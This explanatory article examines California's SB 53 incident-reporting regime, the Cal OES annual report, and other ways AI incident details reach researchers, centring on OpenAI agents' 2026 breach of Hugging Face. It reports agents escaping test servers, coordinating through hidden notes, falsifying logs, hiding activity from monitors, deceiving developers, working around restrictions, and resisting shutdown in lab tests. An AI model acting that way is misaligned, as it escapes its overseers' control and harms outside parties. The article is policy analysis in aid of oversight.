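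A company that discloses an incident also controls which questions outsiders can investigate. OpenAI restricted the METR and Redwood Research investigators to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity earlier. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how serious OpenAI's security failures were or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told the site that it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when. If SB 53's four required fields were public, they would not settle that question, but they would give outsiders a basic record that did not depend on a company choosing to publish.

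KQED noted that California required companies to disclose data breaches publicly but had no equivalent requirement for an AI company whose model escaped. Data breach notices are embarrassing and can lead to lawsuits, and AI companies might give both as reasons for wanting confidentiality.

The Legislature also offers some support for openness in its findings, where it calls for legislation that will "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced AI systems. SB 53 tries to do this partly through an anonymized annual report, but yearly reporting is slow.

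Much of the disagreement is about how detailed the reports are. SB 53 requires only four fields, and a report limited to those will rarely help an attacker. A full technical account, which the law doesn't require, could reveal an unfixed flaw, and a company might refuse to write one without a promise of secrecy. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published far more than the required fields about the July breach. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that these voluntary accounts were probably more helpful to the state than what it would receive under SB 53.

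The exemption therefore makes more sense for the detailed reports that companies write voluntarily than for the short ones they are required to write, but it protects both equally, and long after the danger has passed. Companies themselves often disclose problems sooner. Guru told legislators that when someone finds a way around one of Anthropic's safeguards, the company fixes the problem and then publishes it.

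## The anonymized annual report and when it arrives

Most outside researchers will never see an incident report. The public will instead get an annual summary from Cal OES. Section 22757.13(g) of the Business and Professions Code requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor a report, "beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter," with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The Attorney General must produce a separate annual report on employee disclosures.

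### What goes in and what stays out

The law limits the annual report to incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Cal OES must review every report from a frontier developer, so those incidents should all appear eventually. An incident reported by a member of the public can appear only if the office chooses to review that report.

The annual report also covers incidents rather than filings, so Cal OES can leave out an event if it reviews the filing and decides that the event did not meet the definition. Researchers would then lose the borderline cases, which would best show how the office interprets the deception test. If a developer and a victim report the same event, Cal OES has to notice the overlap and count the event once.

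The California Legislature did not define "anonymized" or "aggregated". Anonymizing could mean deleting the names of companies and models, or removing every detail that would let a reader identify them. CalMatters expects the public won't learn which models pose a threat. The act sets no minimum level of detail, so a single sentence giving the total might be enough to comply.

SB 53 limits what Cal OES can reveal in the annual report. The office "shall not include" information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or information that another law prohibits it from disclosing. This is stricter than the rule for sending individual reports to other officials, which only requires Cal OES to "strongly consider" such risks. Embarrassment is not on the list, so a company could not object to an entry just because it might lose customers.

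A company that redacts its safety framework must explain the redaction as far as it can, but Cal OES does not have to describe what it leaves out of the annual report. It could omit a whole category of information without a note, and readers might then take a heavily edited report as a sign that few incidents occurred.

### Where to find it

The duty to put the annual report online comes from section 9795 of the Government Code, which covers agency reports to the Legislature in general. SB 53 cites that section but doesn't mention online posting itself. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*, the agency files the report electronically with the chief administrative officer of each house and with the Legislative Counsel, who is the Legislature's lawyer. It also sends every member a summary of no more than one page. A version of the section that the California Legislature (2010)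 passed also requires a state agency to post the report on its own website.

If Cal OES failed to post the report, a researcher could request a copy, because SB 53's exemption from the Public Records Act does not cover the annual report.

The Legislative Counsel must also keep a public online list of the reports agencies owe, with each report's due date and filing date, according to the legal website FindLaw. The state's entry for this report lists due dates of 1 January each year from 2027 to 2038 but no filings. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page, where the office posts such documents, has nothing on SB 53 either. The first annual report had therefore not appeared by early December 2026.

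The first annual report might not arrive by 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to finish its first review of the act's definitions "on or before" that date, but it requires Cal OES to produce annual reports "beginning" on that date. Cal OES could argue that any day in 2027 would comply, though the state's own list gives 1 January as the deadline. The act sets no penalty for a late report.

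The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that runs the SB 53 portal, has written this kind of report before. According to FindLaw's copy of the education code, school districts and county education offices must tell the center about any cyberattack that affects more than 500 pupils or staff, and the center must summarize the number and types of attacks in a report due by 1 January each year. Cal OES posts the results online. Its *Cal CSIC Local Educational Agency Cybersecurity Report* is nine pages long, and it is reasonable to guess that the SB 53 report will be similar.

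However, the center has four deadlines in two days, including the one for the school report. Another statute reproduced by FindLaw requires it to report to the Legislature by 31 December 2026 on the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, and to develop an AI cybersecurity playbook by 1 January 2027.

### How long an incident takes to appear

If a company discovers a critical safety incident on 10 January 2027, it must report the incident to Cal OES by 25 January. The first annual report will already have been due, so the incident can first appear in the next one, on 1 January 2028, 356 days after its discovery.

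An incident discovered in December can appear in the annual report from about three weeks to more than two years later, depending on when Cal OES reviews it. The act sets no deadline for the review.

| Discovered | Due at Cal OES | Cal OES finishes its review | Earliest annual report | Days after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | 25 January 2027 | During 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 356 |
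| 10 December 2027 | 25 December 2027 | By 31 December 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 22 |
| 10 December 2027 | 25 December 2027 | During 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 388 |
| 10 December 2027 | 25 December 2027 | During 2029 | 1 January 2030 | 753 |

The 22-day case is unlikely because Cal OES would have to review the incident in the week after Christmas and add it to an almost finished report. If the office stops adding incidents on 1 December to leave time for writing, anything it reviews later that month will wait another year.

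The average wait is about six and a half months if companies file on the last permitted day, Cal OES reviews each report immediately, and incidents are spread evenly over the year. A slow review makes it longer. All these figures start from the day the company discovers the incident, which may be weeks after it happened.

The Hugging Face breach shows how slow the annual report is. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July 2026, and the public knew by the next day. METR and Redwood Research published their independent investigation 37 days after OpenAI made the link. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident and Cal OES had reviewed it promptly, the annual report could have mentioned it 165 days after the link, without naming OpenAI.

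### Which international assessments could use it

Anyone can cite the annual report, unlike the incident reports behind it. This matters to people who write international assessments, because they need evidence their readers can check. But these assessments have their own deadlines, and an incident can come too late for both the annual report and the assessment.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, after writing ended on 5 December 2024. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Subject experts review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organizations, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. A document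 published on 1 January would be hard to fit into that process a month before release.

If later editions of the International AI Safety Report also stop taking evidence in early December, each annual report from Cal OES will miss that winter's edition by a few weeks and have to wait for the next one. Bengio added a note to the first edition about test results for a new OpenAI model that had appeared after the writing ended, and he could do the same for an alarming figure from California. The team also published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explained that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. A similar update in 2027 could cover the first annual report from Cal OES within months.

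The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 scientists, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a global meeting on AI governance in Geneva (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave no fixed cut-off date and said the report was based on the best evidence available at the time of publication. The report cites an article from May 2026, so the panel was still adding sources within about two months of release.

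California's reporting schedule suits the UN panel better. The next annual report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a second global meeting, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. That leaves the panel roughly four months to read whatever Cal OES publishes in January. The panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues.

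If both series continue to appear yearly at about the same times, and Cal OES publishes on 1 January, these are the first full editions that could use an incident from the annual report:

| Incident | Annual report | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered in July 2026 and reviewed that year | 1 January 2027 | 2027 edition | Early 2028 |
| Discovered on 10 January 2027 and reviewed that year | 1 January 2028 | 2028 edition | Early 2029 |
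| Discovered on 10 December 2027 and reviewed in 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 2029 edition | Early 2030 |

In the last two rows, more than two years pass between the discovery and the *International AI Safety Report*, and the models involved would probably be obsolete by then. An incident that a company discloses itself can appear in the report much sooner. The METR and Redwood Research investigation was published in August 2026, in time for an edition in early 2027, but an official count that included the same event could not appear until 2028.

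The delay matters because both assessments have little of this kind of evidence. The UN panel wrote that cases of AI agents violating instructions are accumulating, but the example in its summary comes from laboratory tests, in which systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Even brief official figures on incidents outside those tests would be useful.

### Three incidents from a handful of companies

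Few companies are subject to SB 53, and few events meet its definition of an incident, so the annual report will probably cover very few incidents. That makes it hard for the report to be both anonymous and informative.

Suppose Cal OES reviews three incidents during 2027. One is the hypothetical laboratory accident from earlier, in which a model ignored an order to stop an experiment and a technician inhaled fumes. In the other two, a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring.

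| Incident | Category | Internal use? | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | Loss of control | Yes | March |
| Coding agent used by the company's own staff hides its activity from a monitor | Deception | Yes | June |
| Model available to customers feeds false records to its developer's monitor | Deception | No | October |

If Cal OES published this table without the first column, every name and description would be gone, but a reporter who had heard that someone was hurt at an AI company's laboratory in March would still recognize the first row. If a company had withdrawn a new model for a week in October without explaining why, people would connect that with the third row. The companies themselves would learn even more. The one that filed the June report would know that the monitoring failure in October was a competitor's.

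At the other extreme, Cal OES could write: "In 2027 the office reviewed three critical safety incidents, which involved loss of control and deceptive behavior by models." That would protect everybody, but a researcher could not tell how many incidents involved deception, or whether any of the models were available to the public.

A reasonable middle course is to publish separate totals. Cal OES could report that one incident involved loss of control and two involved deception, and separately that two were associated with internal use and one was not. Readers could not then tell whether the laboratory accident was one of the internal cases.

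Separate totals can still reveal details of a particular incident. If all three incidents had involved internal use, anyone could work out that the loss-of-control incident did too. Cal OES would have to check for this each year.

The breakdown by category is the most valuable. Without it, a total of three could mean three injured people or three cases of deception that hurt no one. It is also fairly safe to publish unless an incident has already been in the news, in which case the annual report adds little to what people know. Cal OES could probably publish the breakdown by internal use too, as long as it does not combine the two.

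The month of an incident is the detail most likely to be removed, because it is the easiest to match with news stories and product releases. Without it, researchers could not tell whether a problem continued after an upgrade, since AI companies replace their models so often that incidents in January and December may involve different generations. Giving the half of the year instead would keep some of this information, but with three incidents even that may reveal too much.

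Cal OES might be more cautious than this. Health agencies often withhold counts below about ten because small counts could identify patients. If Cal OES did the same, researchers might learn only that there were "fewer than ten" incidents. SB 53 does not require anything so strict, and a large company needs less protection than a patient.

The center's school report is easier to anonymize because California has about a thousand school districts. SB 53 will cover fewer companies than that, but the number of incidents may grow. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents in which models exploit unknown software flaws or break into outside databases to become more frequent and consequential as AI improves. Cal OES could also publish running totals, since a breakdown of 12 incidents over four years would reveal less about any one company than a breakdown of three incidents in one year.

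The annual report cannot include information that companies did not send. For example, the four required fields do not cover how a company detected a problem, so the report may be unable to show how long incidents went unnoticed, even though that figure would not identify anyone.

### What a count of zero would mean

The first annual report could well contain no incidents, since Cal OES considered even the Hugging Face breach below the threshold. Some people would probably cite the lack of incidents as good news about AI safety.

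But a count of zero could mean that the reporting threshold was high, that incidents went unreported, or that the year was safe. It could also mean that reports were still awaiting review, because the annual report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

Something serious probably happened in 2026. On 18 November, the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If Cal OES reports zero incidents on 1 January, its report would seem to conflict with the Governor's statement. Both could be true, because most of those escapes may not have been critical safety incidents under SB 53.

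A rough calculation shows that a count of zero is weak evidence of a calm year when the threshold is high. Suppose a researcher thinks the industry was equally likely to have had a calm year, with two serious control failures, or a dangerous one, with 20. Suppose also that each failure independently has a 2% chance of meeting the definition and reaching the annual report. The chance of a zero count is then 96% in the calm year and 67% in the dangerous one. After seeing a zero count, the researcher should raise the probability of a calm year from 50% to only 59%.

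If half of all serious failures reached the annual report, the chance of a report of zero incidents in the dangerous year would be about one in a million, so a zero would be very strong evidence of a calm year. Nobody knows the true share, but it is probably much closer to 2% than to half, given that an attack involving about 700 agents does not count.

The number of incidents also varies by chance from year to year. Even if every company reported perfectly and incidents averaged two a year over the long run, about one year in seven would have none.

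Other reporting systems have thresholds that exclude some incidents. In Britain, operators of essential services must report incidents with "a significant impact on the continuity" of those services, so the theft of a hospital's files might not appear in the figures if it didn't interrupt the hospital's work. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) examined whether researchers could use freedom of information requests to study the cyberattacks reported under these rules. Researchers can't use the same approach in California because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests.

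A count of zero in California also would not mean that regulators elsewhere had received no reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, which also leaves out near misses but gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model disabled part of a power grid, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries, its developer would probably have to report the incident in Europe, but not in California unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that met the deception test.

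### What researchers could still learn

A count above zero would be much stronger evidence than a count of zero because it would give a minimum number of serious incidents, though the true number could be far higher. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that people working on government policy, research and regulation were enthusiastic about even a lower bound on how often incidents occur, because it would help them assess risks and communicate with other departments.

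One confirmed case of deception would be especially informative. A developer would normally report it only after concluding that its own model had deceived it in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies have good reasons to avoid that conclusion, so a researcher should take it seriously even without knowing which company reached it.

Researchers could also compare the count with publicly known events. If Cal OES reports three incidents and only one known event could qualify, at least two happened without the public finding out. That would be the first official measure of how many incidents companies don't make public. If two public events clearly meet the definition and Cal OES reports only one incident, either a company failed to report or the office has not finished its review. A records request for the number of reports received might help show which.

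Trends are harder to interpret. In the US system for reporting crashes by automated vehicles, a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the raw counts as useful for monitoring but not for comparing how safe the systems are. With AI, a rise from one incident to three could mean that the models had become more dangerous, that companies were running three times as many agents, or that one company's lawyers had started to read the deception test more broadly. SB 53 does not require companies to report how much they use their models, so the annual report cannot turn its count into a rate unless Cal OES gets that figure from somewhere else.

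## Other ways incident details reach researchers

Outsiders learned almost everything they know about the AI incidents of 2026 through channels other than SB 53. A victim announced one attack, developers published accounts of others, and researchers uncovered one by reading the edit history of an abandoned website. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, later revealed a few more facts in a lawsuit. These channels differ in how quickly details become public, how many come out, and who decides what to leave out.

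### How the Hugging Face breach became public

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained how an autonomous AI agent had broken in and which kinds of data and credentials it had reached. The company published it on 16 July, three days after ending the intrusion. By then it had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, and wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions.

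A victim can describe what happened on its own servers but often cannot explain why, and databases that rely on the victim's account have the same gap. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a 20 July entry in an international incident monitor, summarizes the attack without naming OpenAI.

OpenAI supplied the missing fact on 21 July, one day after it connected the attack to its own agents. That looks very fast, but the one-day figure leaves out everything OpenAI had noticed earlier. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August makes it possible to put the private and public events in order:

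| Date in 2026 | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI server | No |
| Around 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet; an OpenAI team notices messages between agents and some of the internet access | No |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym test; staff advise that the test does not have to stop | No |
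| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server and shuts it down | No |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | No |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Yes |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents again | No |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | No |
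| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Yes |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds seven points to its statement | Yes |
| August | OpenAI describes the earlier message boards at Black Hat, a security conference | Yes |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | Yes |

OpenAI made its public statement about eight weeks after one of its teams first observed the incident. The company says the delay occurred because the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. A company that discloses an incident promptly once it understands what happened can therefore still take weeks to reach that understanding.

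The public account also became more detailed in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published an update in late July alongside a fuller account from Hugging Face, which OpenAI had contributed to. OpenAI added in the update that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack, so outsiders learned about these intrusions from the developer rather than the victims. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the affected services directly.

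By late August, the available technical detail went far beyond what SB 53 requires. It showed, for example, that the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But it limited its report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents during training and testing. That review covers the questions a regulator or critic would most want answered.

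### Cases that developers published later

Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found the next case, reporting on 4 September that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, which dated from May, and promised a framework for reporting such behavior.

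This is the only route where a developer had no say over what outsiders studied. It works only when agents leave traces on a public site and somebody happens to look. Outsiders could learn from the posts what the agents wrote, but not what instructions they had or when OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI published six safety incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They occurred during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. The examples include agents that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the first reports under OpenAI's new reporting framework.

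By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. It classed two of the four newest as "critical", but it still took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

Victims can also wait months to learn of an incident. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 would probably not have helped, because the breach does not obviously fit the law's definition of a critical safety incident and foreign governments are not among the listed recipients of reports.

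Anthropic made its main disclosure on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to The Business Times, the police system had marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Meta has also disclosed incidents, and Mission Local noted that SB 53 did not cover either company's incidents.

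#### What the published cases can support

Published cases show what kinds of misbehavior are possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens or which company has the biggest problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a catalog of cases that the evaluation group has collected and graded. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had described more individual incidents in enough detail for METR to include them, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's.

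METR also found that public accounts often contain very little information, which makes an incident hard to grade. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the details that tend to matter, such as which tools an agent could use and the reasoning it wrote down before it acted. A one-paragraph case summary may include neither. The paper therefore recommends that developers keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

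Two more incidents in METR's catalog came from companies that shared them anonymously. Cal OES will also anonymize incidents in its annual report, but METR could grade the individual cases and publish the results. However, companies took part voluntarily and could choose which incidents to share.

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, the watchdog group that has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. He told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like the wiki episode. The record supports both points, since OpenAI promised its framework only after outsiders had found an incident it had not disclosed, and it can change the framework at any time.

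### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach, and their work produced the year's most detailed evidence of how AI agents behave during an incident. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with the company on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

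The investigation showed how the agents cheated and falsified logs. It also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A report with only the four fields SB 53 requires would have included none of these details.

#### What the investigators could see

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 for the third visit. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It substantially revised and expanded its report because of the new data. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public would have received a less reliable account, and neither readers nor the investigators would have known how much was missing.

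The team could not run the model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. The team therefore could not take the basic scientific step of putting the model in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same thing again. Before the report came out, METR had listed the access a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the list includes running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. OpenAI provided most of the transcripts and the interviews.

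Another outside group would struggle to repeat the work even if it had the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the investigators estimate that analyzing the data with GPT-5.6 Sol used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI gave them for free.

#### What they agreed not to examine

The agreement covered seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. The question is reasonable, though a yes would also shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

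OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which leave out the warning signs in May and the agents' later takeover of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. That makes sense for a study of the attack, but not for a study of how OpenAI lost control of its agents.

Every question outside the seven was off limits. The report's authors list several, including:

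- whether the breach was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behavior arose during training;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- how far the security compromise went;
- how well OpenAI investigated the breach and planned to fix the problems.

Researchers can use the report as strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but not as evidence that OpenAI behaved responsibly. The lack of comment in it about the company does not mean the investigators found nothing wrong. The investigators also could not check OpenAI's technical report, because they did not see it before publication.

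OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the public version to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The authors state that, except where they say so in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

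The authors took no payment from OpenAI, but METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this worry affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator that needs a company's permission to work will face the same pressure, however honest its staff are.

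### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State attorneys general can demand incident details without permission. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the breach. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August that Alabama, a member of the coalition, had issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Abdullahi's *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) reported that California had also issued one by early October.

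California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The title page lists California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. That fits Cal OES's view that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, although an unlawful business practices claim can also rest on violations of other laws.

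The most valuable sentence in the complaint for researchers alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases a month earlier. If all 19 are among the 80, at least three-quarters of the incidents were still unpublished at that point. The comparison is rough because the state may be using "lost control" for a wider or narrower group of events than OpenAI counts in its published cases. Most of the 80 could also be real failures that fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

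Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If so, a prosecutor with subpoenas received less detail about some matters than METR and Redwood Research got by invitation.

OpenAI disputes this picture. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the company's work since the breach as "extensive and transparent" and pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organizations and its disclosure framework. OpenAI also says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's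 office.

The two sides seem to disagree about who discovered the breach. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI writes in its technical report that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it then told Hugging Face. A trial could settle this with internal records and sworn testimony, which no other route offers.

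But a complaint contains one side's allegations, and Bonta makes these "based on information and belief". Researchers can cite the figure of 80 as something the Attorney General says OpenAI admitted, not as an established count. More evidence may come out as the case proceeds, but the parties can ask the judge to seal sensitive documents, and a settlement could end the case before most of the evidence becomes public. The lawyers will also look for evidence that helps prove their claims, which may not include the facts researchers need to estimate an incident rate.

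Smalley reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution, and a court order against unfair practices. Such an order could in principle require better disclosure, depending on the judge.

### What employees can disclose

Employees often know about an incident before anyone outside the company. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they speak up, but it directs them to officials and colleagues rather than to researchers or journalists.

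According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, any employee of a developer has protection when reporting a suspected violation of the law, including a missing incident report or a false statement about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", the staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, have protection when they warn of a danger that breaks no law.

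| | Suspected violation of law | Danger from a catastrophic risk, with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| Outside the company, they may tell | A government or law enforcement agency, or a public body conducting an inquiry | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Inside the company, they may tell | A manager with authority over them, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A manager with authority over them, or a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
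| Protection for telling a researcher or journalist | Not under these rules | Not under these rules |

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a small safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible.

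The protections in SB 53 do not cover contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models. They also do not cover organizations that evaluate models, either when they report a danger or when they help a government investigation. For example, SB 53 would not protect an outside evaluator who saw something alarming while visiting a developer and told the Attorney General.

A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who use it monthly updates on their complaints, and brief its board every quarter. These rules may fix problems, but they produce nothing for outsiders to read. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, though the affected employee can also sue for damages.

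SB 53 requires the state to publish only one document from these disclosures, the Attorney General's anonymized annual report, due from 2027. It includes reports from covered employees, so a warning from an ordinary engineer about a missing incident report might not be in it. Researchers could still compare it with the Cal OES count. If several safety employees went to the Attorney General in a year when Cal OES counted no incidents, researchers would have reason to suspect that companies were under-reporting, or that the definition of an incident excluded things the companies' own staff considered dangerous.

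#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

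The public evidence does not settle who is right, but the dispute reveals a gap in SB 53. METR is not a government agency and is not on the law's list of people to whom a covered employee may safely report a danger. If an employee told METR something the company considered secret, SB 53 would probably not protect the employee, however serious the risk was, though other employment laws might.

Outside investigators rely on conversations with company staff. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the company had assembled its datasets, and found several of them forthcoming. The three dismissed researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff become more cautious with evaluators as a result, future investigations could become less informative even if their written terms stay the same.

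### Filings in New York, Illinois and the European Union

A company that has to report an incident in California may also have to report it to other governments, which might disclose more to researchers. The two other American states that may require a report are unlikely to disclose more.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share California's definition of a critical safety incident, but the three states could interpret it differently. If New York decided that a breach like Hugging Face's was reportable, that would be evidence against Cal OES's narrower reading.

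When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said companies would report incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it produced no evidence in 2026. New York's general public records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and anything that another statute exempts, so a detailed incident report would probably be withheld there too.

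Illinois does not look more open than California. Arnold and Llerena warn that information about internal use could end up "locked away" in a state agency, and they give an Illinois agency as their example.

The European Union covers more kinds of incident than SB 53 and sets shorter deadlines for some of them. Under its code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the European AI Office and national authorities, not to the public (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). If the Hugging Face breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and the five days began when OpenAI made the link, a report was due by 25 July. The German wiki episode does not fit neatly into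 any of the categories, according to The Next Web, so misbehavior that causes no measurable harm could also go unreported in Europe.

The EU's confidentiality rules, as written, are somewhat looser. The EU's general document-access law, Regulation 1049/2001, gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents from the European Commission, which includes the AI Office. The Commission can withhold documents to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. SB 53 does not give Cal OES a similar public-interest test to apply.

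This advantage may be small. The AI Act separately requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and a requester would have to show that the public interest outweighs that protection. A European researcher could reasonably ask for the number of reports, their dates and the category of each incident, but a full technical account would be much harder to get.

### The routes compared

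The delays below run to the point when outsiders could read the information, not when an official received it.

| Route | Example | Delay | Detail | Who chose the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's disclosure | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days after the attack ended | How the attack worked and what it reached, but not whose model it was | The victim |
| Developer's account of a known attack | OpenAI on the Hugging Face breach | 1 day after OpenAI made the link; 37 days for the technical report | High on technical events, low on management decisions | The developer |
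| Developer's published cases | OpenAI's 19 cases; Anthropic's October report | Often two months or more | Varies, often thin | The developer |
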